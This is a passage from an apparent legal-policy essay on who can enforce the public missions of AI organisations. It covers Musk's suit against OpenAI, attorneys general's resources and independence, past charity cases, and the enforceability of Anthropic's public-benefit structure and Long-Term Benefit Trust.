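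Musk's lawsuit may also have given the attorneys general more leverage in their 2025 negotiations with OpenAI, which had to complete its restructuring by the end of that year to secure a $40 billion funding round. Michael Dorff, who heads a business-law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, called a pending trial "a pretty big impediment", partly because directors who went ahead could be personally liable if a court later ruled the conversion illegal. In May 2025, two months after the injunction ruling, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control.

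It is difficult to say how much of this was Musk's doing. The attorneys general were pressing OpenAI at the same time, and Delaware credits them with the change. The lawsuit also did not stop OpenAI from completing the revised restructuring that October, six months before the trial. Most plausibly, Musk made OpenAI more willing to compromise, while the officials had the power to decide what it had to concede.

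Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets may have increased the value of the stake the charity received. Meyer suggested that the attorneys general could have objected to any plan that gave the charity less than Musk had offered. The charity ended up with a stake worth about $130 billion, whereas OpenAI's first plan had reportedly valued the charity's share at about $30 billion. But investors' valuation of the whole company also rose during 2025, which would have made any stake worth more.

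Despite these benefits, the suit burdened both OpenAI and public officials. OpenAI spent 21 months defending the case, with lawyers from at least two large firms, and many of the 26 claims in Musk's November 2024 complaint had little to do with its mission. For example, in the March 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers considered claims that OpenAI had told investors not to fund rivals and had shared board members with Microsoft. Musk's evidence for the first was mainly news articles, and the board members had left before he complained about them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the two attorneys general to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". This request gave them another dispute to deal with.

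The lack of a finding on the mission is a bigger disappointment. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) reports that Molo told jurors that if they did not hold OpenAI liable, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money. The jurors stopped at the question of whether Musk had sued in time, so their verdict does not settle whether that is allowed.

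### Which problems were particular to Musk

Musk was an unusually poor representative of the public. In 2023 he founded xAI, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. In February 2018 he had suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". He asked the court for an injunction to stop OpenAI from transferring any material assets, then offered to buy all of them on February 10, 2025, the week after the injunction hearing. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the offer undermined his claim that a transfer would cause irreparable harm. Before the trial she also let OpenAI use evidence about xAI, because Musk's financial incentives were "directly at issue".

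Musk lost because of what he had known and when, not because of his motives. A plaintiff with better motives but the same knowledge would also have lost. California refused to make him a relator because of his motives, but he could still sue as a donor.

Musk knew more than most donors because he had been co-chair of OpenAI's board and Altman sent him drafts that other donors may never have seen. But OpenAI announced the 2019 restructuring publicly, so even a small donor who followed the news would have had trouble explaining a five-year delay in suing.

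A more sympathetic plaintiff would still have faced several of Musk's difficulties. Suppose a retired engineer gave OpenAI $1 million in 2016, with a signed letter saying that the charity must always control the technology it developed. She has no stake in a rival and wants nothing for herself. The letter would make it much easier for her than for Musk to prove a trust. On Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, she could also sue as the trust's settlor.

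The engineer might still have time to challenge the 2025 restructuring, since a three-year limit running from that October would expire in October 2028. OpenAI would reply that she should have sued when the technology left the charity in 2019. She would answer that the charity had controlled the subsidiary until 2025, which is a better argument than any Musk had. But she would have to pay for the case, and few people could afford one this large. If she won, a judge might limit the remedy to her $1 million.

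The attorney general could rely on the purpose in the charity's certificate of incorporation, so he would not need the engineer's letter. He could also ask for a remedy covering all the charity's assets.

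## Evidence on the resources and independence of each kind of enforcer

An attorney general can ask a court for more remedies than a donor can, and has longer to sue. These advantages help little if the office has no staff to bring the case, or if the official has reasons other than its merits to bring or drop it. Private litigants can also run short of money or have motives of their own.

### How many people supervise charities

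*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study of American charity regulators. In 2013 and 2014 the researchers surveyed the offices responsible for charities in the states, the District of Columbia and several territories, and interviewed officials at 39 of them. The 48 jurisdictions that reported had about 355 staff in total, including lawyers, accountants, investigators and support staff.

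Most attorneys general had very few of these people. The table counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time lawyers make one.

| Staff working on charities | Attorney general's offices |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 16 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 9 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 6 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 3 |
| 10 or more | 7 |

Even if all 355 people had worked only on California's 110,000 registered charities, each would have had about 310 to watch.

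Offices this small depend on charities to tell them about major changes, but many states do not require them to. Of 44 attorney general's offices, 43 percent were entitled to notice of a merger, but only 14 percent to notice of an amendment to a charity's founding document. So in most states a charity could apparently rewrite its purpose without telling the attorney general. When asked what they most often pursued, 62 percent of officials named fundraising abuses, 36 percent named charity governance, and 36 percent named the enforcement of trusts.

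The survey did not count cases, so it cannot show how much enforcement there was. Nearly every office wrote letters to charities and 79 percent used formal litigation such as injunctions, but an office that sought one injunction in five years could give the same answer as one that sought ten a year. A shortage of lawsuits is also weak evidence of neglect. Cindy Lott, the lead author, explained in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Shifting Boundaries in Nonprofit Regulation and Enforcement* that officials would almost always prefer to fix a problem quietly, and that as a result "we don't know the true extent of enforcement".

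A later Urban Institute brief using the same data found that staffing was related to the scope of an office's enforcement and outreach. This is consistent with money being the main constraint, but a state that gives charities higher priority might both hire more staff and do more with them.

The figures are more than a decade old. Lott and colleagues promised the offices anonymity, so Delaware's answer isn't public. The count probably understates what an attorney general can do in a high-priority case, because most offices borrow lawyers from other divisions and some hire outside experts, as Delaware did for OpenAI. The shortage is likely to matter much more if a small AI nonprofit such as EleutherAI drifts from its purpose, because officials might never make the case a priority.

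### The Hershey trust

Staff numbers say nothing about whose interests an office serves. The best-known study of that question concerns a chocolate company.

Milton Hershey left control of his company to a trust that pays for a school for needy children. In July 2002 the trustees announced they would sell the controlling stake to diversify the trust's investments, and the company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He opposed the sale because it would harm the local community, and obtained a preliminary injunction. The trustees dropped the sale shortly afterwards, and the shares fell to $65.

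Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used these price movements to measure the cost of Fisher's intervention. They ran an event study, comparing the company's share returns around the news with the returns predicted from the wider market, and attributing the difference to the news. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million belonging to the trust, which existed to support the school.

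According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, a hostile account, Fisher defended his position by telling the court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", a principle that supporters of public enforcement would recognise. That principle let him weigh a town's interests against those of the pupils the trust was for. California's attorney general had made a similar mistake over the osteopathic college in *Holt*.

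The study is good evidence that an attorney general can cost a charity a great deal of money while claiming to protect it. It is weaker evidence about why Fisher acted. He was running for governor and had an obvious reason to side with the town, but share prices cannot show whether he would have done the same in a year without an election. They also don't reflect the jobs a buyer might have cut or what Hershey himself would have wanted, and even Philanthropy Roundtable accepts that a trustee could reasonably have opposed the sale.

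Nobody can repeat the study for OpenAI's restructuring, because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange. But the promises OpenAI made about staying in California also reflect an official's concern for the local economy.

### Health insurers in the 1990s

The closest precedents for OpenAI's restructuring are the conversions of nonprofit health insurers into for-profit companies in the 1990s. The insurers had built their businesses as nonprofits, often with tax advantages, and officials had to decide how much of the value should stay with charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation and others see the same struggle in OpenAI's case.

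Three states show how much the results varied:

- **California.** In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a new company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares. It argued that it had not converted and so owed charity nothing. After consumer groups and legislators objected, the state regulator of health plans insisted on a settlement, and in 1996 two foundations received the more than $3 billion that OpenAI's critics now cite.
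- **Missouri.** The insurance regulator approved a similar reorganisation of the state's Blue Cross plan in 1994. Two years later a new view prevailed, and the regulator and the attorney general fought the plan in court. The dispute ended in 2000 with a large new health foundation.
- **Georgia.** The insurance commissioner approved a conversion in 1996 without requiring any payment to charity. A group of charities sued, and a settlement in 1998 produced a foundation with roughly $80 million.

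California's result is the best argument for public enforcement in this record, although an appointed regulator, not the attorney general, secured it, and outsiders had to press for it first. In Georgia, officials did not protect the value, and private plaintiffs recovered some of it. Missouri's officials changed their minds after a deal had closed. That should encourage anyone who thinks the 2025 agreements with OpenAI were too generous, though the Missouri regulators had not signed anything like Bonta's memorandum.

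These are well-known cases, so they can't be used to calculate how often officials succeed. They also involved assets that were easier to value than OpenAI's. WellPoint's shares traded publicly, while the value of the profits OpenAI's charity gave up depended on guesses about artificial general intelligence.

### New York and the National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA), America's main gun-rights group, is a charitable nonprofit under New York law. Letitia James called it a "terrorist organization" when she ran for attorney general in 2018, and promised to investigate it. In August 2020 she sued the NRA and four current or former executives, alleging that the executives had spent the group's money on themselves and their friends. She asked the court to dissolve the NRA.

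The NRA replied that James was punishing it for its politics. In January 2021 it filed for bankruptcy in Texas, but a judge there dismissed the case because the NRA was using it to gain an advantage over James. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen, who heard the New York case, rejected James's request to dissolve the NRA because the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the organisation and its members, and lesser remedies were available. In June he dismissed the NRA's claims of political retaliation, finding that James had good grounds to investigate.

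In February 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, had cost it $5.4 million, about $1 million of which he had already repaid. It also found that the NRA had failed to look after its charitable assets properly. Cohen later barred LaPierre from holding office at the NRA for ten years, but refused to appoint the outside monitor that James wanted.

James's remarks give reason to doubt her impartiality, but the verdict suggests that her case was sound even if she had a political motive. The money LaPierre owed went back to the NRA, and Cohen removed the remedy that looked most like an attack on the organisation's views.

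Courts offer much less protection when an attorney general spares a charity for political reasons. If New York had elected an attorney general who admired the NRA, nobody could have asked Cohen to review a decision to leave LaPierre alone. One case cannot show how often politics decides which charities attorneys general investigate, and when they spare one for political reasons, there is hardly any public record.

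### AI money in Delaware's 2026 election

Jennings sought a third term as Delaware's attorney general in 2026. In the September Democratic primary, she faced Dwayne Bensing, a civil rights lawyer who thought she was too soft on corporations, and Patty Rickman, an author and small-business owner.

Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG*, traced the money behind each campaign shortly before the vote.

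| Campaign or group | Money spent, planned or in the bank |
|---|---|
| The Statehouse Fund, supporting Jennings | $500,000 |
| Jennings's own campaign | About $475,000 |
| Justice For All, supporting Jennings | About $150,000 |
| Bensing's campaign | About $125,000 |
| Rickman's campaign | About $10,600 |

The Statehouse Fund says it promotes AI regulation. It had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national group. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had given Public First Action $40 million since February. The advertisements Baker describes praised Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration and apparently did not mention AI. Anthropic said its donations were for education and policy work and "can not be used to influence the election of any candidate". Bensing asked why, in that case, Anthropic had not given the money to a group that stays out of politics.

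Michael Houghton, the Wilmington lawyer who founded Justice For All and was its largest donor, had once done what he called limited legal work for OpenAI. He said that he took no part in the restructuring talks, that OpenAI had given his group nothing, and that he was supporting a friend of more than 25 years.

Jennings won the primary easily (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*), and Democrats kept every statewide office in November (Byrne, 2026, *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races*). She was the incumbent and had the governor's support, so she might well have won without the outside money.

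There is no evidence that the money affected Jennings's treatment of OpenAI. She began reviewing its plans in October 2024, long before the Statehouse Fund's advertisements. But the episode is a problem for the view that elections guarantee independence. A group funded largely through a rival's donations spent four times as much on the race as her strongest opponent had in total, and her office's subpoena to OpenAI became public two months after the primary. OpenAI could use this to question her motives, just as Bensing could question whether she would be tough on Anthropic, which is also a Delaware corporation.

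The amounts are small by the industry's standards. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported that by the end of June the two largest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million for federal races. One percent of that would have more than covered the cost of every campaign in the Delaware table.

Companies can also gain access to attorneys general between elections. WHYY's *'Junket to play with giraffes'* found that Jennings had attended five events since 2021 paid for by the Attorney General Alliance, a nonprofit whose corporate sponsors include Amazon and Meta. One was a week-long conference in South Africa that included a safari. She had not disclosed the trips as gifts, and said the state's ethics commission had told her she did not need to. She also pointed out that she had sued Amazon and Meta. That is a reasonable response,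 but the lawsuits cannot rule out influence over smaller decisions made out of public view.

### Lobbying by OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI has spent heavily on access to government. CalMatters (2025) reported that the company had increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold in a year and had hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in California's capital for the first time. According to a Politico report relayed by Awesome Capital's *Sam Altman quietly taps top Democrat* (2025), OpenAI also hired well-connected Democrats, including former US senator Laphonza Butler and Debbie Mesloh, a longtime associate of Kamala Harris. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reports that the decision by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed "a heavy lobbying campaign".

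Much of this effort went into legislation. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode says OpenAI worked to weaken safety laws in California and New York, partly through their governors (quoted in an article on the group's website, Encode AI 2026). Calvin is one of the company's most active opponents. OpenAI says it only suggested ways to bring California's law into line with other standards.

Rivals also wrote to the attorneys general. In December 2024 Meta urged Bonta to block OpenAI's first plan, warning that approval could encourage start-ups that are "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable", according to Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI's for-profit conversion too*. The argument is serious, even coming from a competitor. Meta also told Bonta that Musk was "qualified and well positioned" to represent Californians, according to Slashdot's *Meta Asks the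 US Government To Block OpenAI's Switch To a For-Profit*. Bonta's office clearly disagreed, since it refused to let Musk sue in the people's name.

None of this shows that lobbying changed an official's decision. Bonta accepted the restructuring after OpenAI's campaign but sued the company 13 months later, so any goodwill the campaign won did not last. The 2025 outcome is just as consistent with an official who thought a negotiated deal was safer than a trial. The record does show that both OpenAI and its competitors thought the attorneys general were worth persuading, while the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit had only volunteers and a few nonprofits to speak for them.

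### Who can pay for a private suit

Private litigants don't face elections, but they must fund their own cases. Musk's federal case lasted 21 months and Turner's more than six years. Encode, one of the groups that follow OpenAI most closely, had three full-time employees in October 2025, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). It could file a brief in someone else's lawsuit but could not have paid for Musk's.

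No equivalent of the Lott survey exists for private plaintiffs, so nobody knows how many directors or donors see a breach, ask a lawyer what a lawsuit would cost and give up. The cases that reach a judgment come disproportionately from people with money or unusual determination, so they probably make private enforcement look more practical than it is.

An AI developer's competitors are the people best able to pay for a lawsuit against it, and they may profit from the delay even if they lose. A competitor with standing only has to keep its case alive to gain from delay, while one that writes to an attorney general has to persuade the official first.

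### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk's suit also drew in organisations that were not parties to it. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

Calvin, who is Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the nine requests in the subpoena. Six mention Musk by name, and a seventh concerns his bid for OpenAI. But OpenAI also asked for:

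- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with dates and amounts
- all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it
- all documents about SB 53, which was still a bill at the time and had Encode's support

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received similar demands, although he said neither he nor his group had any part in Musk's case. He thought that complying, a few weeks before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring, would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about it.

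OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly defended the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his view that the subpoenas were a routine part of litigation and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard. He added that first requests normally use the word "all" before lawyers negotiate them down, and that the law firm's process server had phoned Calvin beforehand.

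Kwon's explanation covers most of the nine requests. Musk was a competitor, and Meta had told California's attorney general that Musk should represent the public, so OpenAI had some reason to look for coordination. OpenAI could have checked for this by asking only about Musk, Meta and their money. Calvin and Johnston both say they had no funding from Musk and would have told OpenAI so. Kwon's explanation does not account for the request about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether Musk's gifts created a trust.

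Judges can limit such demands. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that in August 2025 a magistrate judge stopped OpenAI from seeking further evidence about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it until later in the case. Calvin's lawyers objected to the requests for his private messages, and he says OpenAI never replied. But a small group has to hire a lawyer before it can object. In *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena.

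The subpoenas did not silence the groups known to have received them. Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, another recipient named in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, later published the most detailed review of OpenAI's compliance with the 2025 agreements. Public sources do not show whether the subpoenas led other groups to keep quiet.

The subpoenas count partly against private enforcement, since OpenAI could send them only because Musk had sued. The San Francisco Foundation had asked an attorney general to act, but that request alone would not have given OpenAI a right to the foundation's papers. A court could reduce the problem by requiring a charity to get a judge's permission before demanding documents from critics who are not parties to the case.

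Nonprofits may also have a financial reason to hold back. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The recipients work on issues such as AI literacy and veterans' mental health, and nothing suggests that OpenAI chose them to buy their silence. These grants came to only about 0.03 percent of the Foundation's stake in the company. As the Foundation gives away more, a larger share of the groups that might complain about it to an attorney general will have received its money or hope to.

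## Public-benefit companies that no charity controls

OpenAI accepted conditions from two attorneys general because a charity controlled it. No charity has ever controlled Anthropic. Its capital came from investors who expect a return, and its public purpose is a clause in its certificate of incorporation.

This removes most of the legal basis for public enforcement, because Anthropic holds no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. A PBC may sell itself or change its purpose. In 2021 Anthropic promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), and it later changed this to "for the long term benefit of humanity". The new wording is no weaker, but Anthropic needed no official's consent to adopt it. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it lets OpenAI Group change its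 purpose.

### The duty to balance

The rules for PBCs take up eight short sections of Delaware's corporation law, in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance three things:

- the shareholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation

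The section does not rank the three, so a board could say it had balanced them whether it held back a model for six months of testing or released it at once.

Section 365(b) makes the duty easy to satisfy. Directors comply if their decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's directors read a report that a new model might help criminals attack hospitals, discuss it for an afternoon, and vote to release the model because a rival is about to release a similar one. A shareholder who thought the risk too high would lose in court if any sensible person could have voted the same way.

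Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over this decision. A failure to balance also does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict or the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies commonly excuse their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. A shareholder who won would therefore probably get an order that the directors reconsider the decision, but no money.

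### Who can sue over the balance

Section 367 lets only shareholders enforce the balancing duty. On the day they sue, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, either 2 percent or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less.

| Value of the company | Stake needed if private | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
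| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $2 million |

The table assumes that all of a company's shares are worth the same. For a company worth $500 billion, listing cuts the required stake from 2 percent to 0.0004 percent.

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public at $83 each. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 of them would have been enough to sue. Before the listing, only a few of its largest investors could have met the threshold alone.

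The listing also gave insiders a way to sue. Some of Anthropic's employees probably own $2 million of its stock, and several could pool their holdings. The three safety researchers imagined earlier could not sue OpenAI's charity, but they might be able to sue Anthropic's directors if they had worked there and kept their shares. They would also have to meet the usual conditions for a derivative suit. Plaintiffs must have owned stock when the board made the decision, so nobody can buy shares after a scandal to sue over it. They must also ask the board to act first, or show why asking would be pointless.

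Customers and the public cannot sue to enforce a company's public-benefit purpose. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A hospital that a criminal attacked with Claude's help could still sue for negligence over its own losses, but not on the ground that Anthropic had neglected the long-term benefit of humanity. The legislature had a fair reason for this rule, since almost everyone could claim an interest in how an AI company behaves.

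No published Delaware decision appears to hold a PBC's directors liable for striking the wrong balance. The nearest authority concerns ordinary companies. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's claim that Meta's directors should have considered the harm Meta did to the rest of his investments, and contrasted Meta with a PBC. Few cases have had a chance to arise. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes that few PBCs are listed, and gives the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva as examples. Section 366 also requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years and only to its shareholders, unless it has promised more.

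Shareholders worried about safety may do better to sue directors for failing to oversee it, a claim that section 367 does not restrict. Directors of any Delaware company must try in good faith to monitor its main legal and safety risks. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, shareholders alleged that Boeing's directors had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. But such a claim covers only harm to the company. If an AI accident hurt strangers and cost its developer little, the suit would recover almost nothing.

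### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that the company would not have to rely on shareholders to protect its purpose. The trust has five trustees who, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, should have no financial interest in the company. It holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors.

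Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, says that the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the board. The qualification matters. As Ortutay explains, the seven seats fall into three groups:

- The trust fills three seats on its own.
- Shareholders fill three seats, and the seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes through a special Class F share.
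- The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Anthropic expects its founders to control the committee.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post based on the certificate in force before the listing, gave the trust four seats and mentioned no such condition. The trust therefore appears to have lost some power when Anthropic went public.

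Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It does have one power over safety under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models. The chief executive and another officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately, but if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the same risk anyway, the trust and the board must both approve the assessment.

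That power is important because it applies when a company is tempted to argue that a competitor would release a similar model, which a company can nearly always say. But the power comes from a company policy, which Anthropic can revise more easily than its certificate.

### Who can enforce the trust

If the trustees neglected their job, almost nobody outside Anthropic could sue them. The trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who could sue, so Anthropic had to decide who could enforce it.

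Anthropic published the trust agreement with its S-1, and Sharma (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Outside shareholders can sue only if they hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power, have held it continuously for a year, and keep it until the case ends. The trustees' own shares and the founders' Class F share do not count towards the total. The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share each have a separate right to enforce the agreement.

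In a company worth $500 billion whose shares all carried votes, a 10 percent stake would cost $50 billion, or 25,000 times what a shareholder needs to sue over the balancing duty. Anyone who first bought Anthropic stock in the public offering cannot qualify before November 2027. Its business partners will also struggle to qualify. Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the time of the listing, but partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes and so presumably do not count.

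The people who can sue have little reason to complain that the trust is too lenient. They include Anthropic and its founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, and any investor with a tenth of the votes, who is more likely to object when the trustees put safety ahead of revenue. The trustees may therefore be more likely to be sued for being too strict than for being too lenient.

The most likely exception is a dissenting trustee, who would be in much the same position as the three trustees who sued in *Holt*. But Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the others could replace a dissenter within a year. A trustee replaced this way has no ruling like *Turner* to rely on, unlike a charity's director in California.

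Delaware's attorney general might claim a right to enforce Anthropic's trust if a court treated the trust's aim as charitable. That would be hard to argue, because the trustees' job is to help the company balance its public purpose against its shareholders' profits, and a charitable trust cannot exist partly to make money for investors. No attorney general appears to have claimed this right.

### Who can change the trust

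For years, outsiders could not tell how easily Anthropic's shareholders could abolish its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or modify the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reported that copies of the certificate obtained from Delaware set a special voting threshold for changes to the trust, but the post's author was still concerned. In early October 2026, loops concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

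Anthropic released the agreement later that month because it wanted to list its shares. Critics had wanted the document since at least 2023, and it became public through disclosure rules that protect investors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which pay nothing and carry votes only on a few matters. Mowshowitz also says the trust will take control of Anthropic once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, says the structure would be very difficult to change because several groups would have to agree.

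Giving employees a say is an unusual and probably useful protection. Many joined Anthropic because of its purpose, and some know more about its models than the trustees do. But they also tend to own ordinary shares, so a dispute over a delayed product could cost them a lot of money. In November 2023 about 700 OpenAI employees helped reverse their board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman. If Anthropic's trustees removed directors who were popular with the staff, the employees might side with the founders.

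No public official has a vote or a right to be notified. If the founders and employees agreed to weaken the trust, outsiders might learn about it from a securities filing, but they could not ask a court to consider whether the change served humanity.

### Companies that gave up the form

A PBC can also drop its public purpose and stop being a PBC. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, it required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve this change, but it repealed that requirement in 2020. Now the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher threshold. Shareholders might argue that the board breached its duty to balance by proposing the change, but they would face the same lenient test as in any other case.

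Musk set up his AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's form of public-benefit company. According to CNBC, xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, between Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI and his second. The public did not learn of the change until August 2025. Nobody had given xAI charitable gifts, and only its shareholders had an obvious right to object.

A company can also lose most of its means of pursuing its purpose without changing its certificate. Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, was a PBC. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Britain's competition regulator investigated and cleared the deal, but had no reason to ask whether it served Inflection's public purpose. An attorney general would probably have asked that question if Inflection had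 been a charity.

These two companies were small compared with Anthropic, but their experience suggests that PBC status does little to hold a company to its purpose once its owners want something else. OpenAI Group is harder to divert from its purpose only because a charity holds special shares in it and two attorneys general have imposed conditions.

### What public officials can still do

The consumer and nuisance laws behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI also apply to Anthropic, as do the Federal Trade Commission's powers. Customers can also sue under consumer law if a company's statements have cost them money. In 2021 buyers of eggs from Vital Farms, a listed PBC, sued it over advertisements about how humanely it treated its hens. Their case did not depend on whether its directors had met their duty to balance competing interests. But such a lawsuit does depend on what the company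 told its customers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed more directly at dangerous AI. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a very large model. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks

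Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The amount is small for a large developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. The duty to follow a published framework is more useful, because an official can check a developer's conduct against a specific document instead of arguing about what benefits humanity.

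SB 53 allows private suits only by employees who work on serious safety risks. They can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger, and can recover their legal fees if they win. This protects the people most likely to notice a problem, but does not let them ask a court to fix it. A customer who had lost money might try to base a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law on a breach of SB 53, but no court seems to have decided whether that would work.

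SB 53 also covers only part of what a PBC promises. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but it could comply fully with the law and still let its shareholders take nearly all the gains from advanced AI.

Securities law gives investors stronger rights than anyone else has. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement, and so can the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic has protected itself with more than 90 pages of warnings, including one that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. Investors would also be suing over a fall in the share price, which may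 have nothing to do with harm to the public.

Gadinis expects the pressure to answer investors' questions to be as powerful as some of Anthropic's formal safeguards. This is plausible, since the listing has already made the trust agreement public. In 2024, Tallarita urged AI companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, and to give outsiders real powers to enforce their missions and strong incentives to use them. Anthropic now discloses that much, but its 10 percent threshold suggests that it does not want many outsiders enforcing the trust.

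### Whether PBCs need a public enforcer

Supporters of a public enforcer point out that Delaware lets only shareholders enforce the duty to balance, even though the duty exists partly to limit what shareholders can demand. The other people a PBC is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce it. A PBC may also gain employees, customers and political goodwill from its stated purpose. If the state recognises that purpose through a special legal form, supporters argue, a state official should be able to check that the company is serious about it.

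Delaware's attorney general can already ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of any Delaware corporation that abuses its powers. Revocation is far too drastic for a dispute over how a board weighed safety against revenue, so supporters of public enforcement would need a milder remedy.

Two European countries have tried milder versions:

- **Britain.** A public regulator oversees community interest companies, a form created in 2005. The regulator can investigate them, remove directors and sue in the company's name. But these companies must keep most of their assets for the community and may pay only limited dividends, which makes them much closer to charities than Anthropic is.
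- **France.** Since 2019 a company there can adopt a public mission and call itself a *société à mission*. An independent body checks its progress. If it fails to meet its goals, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make it stop using the title.

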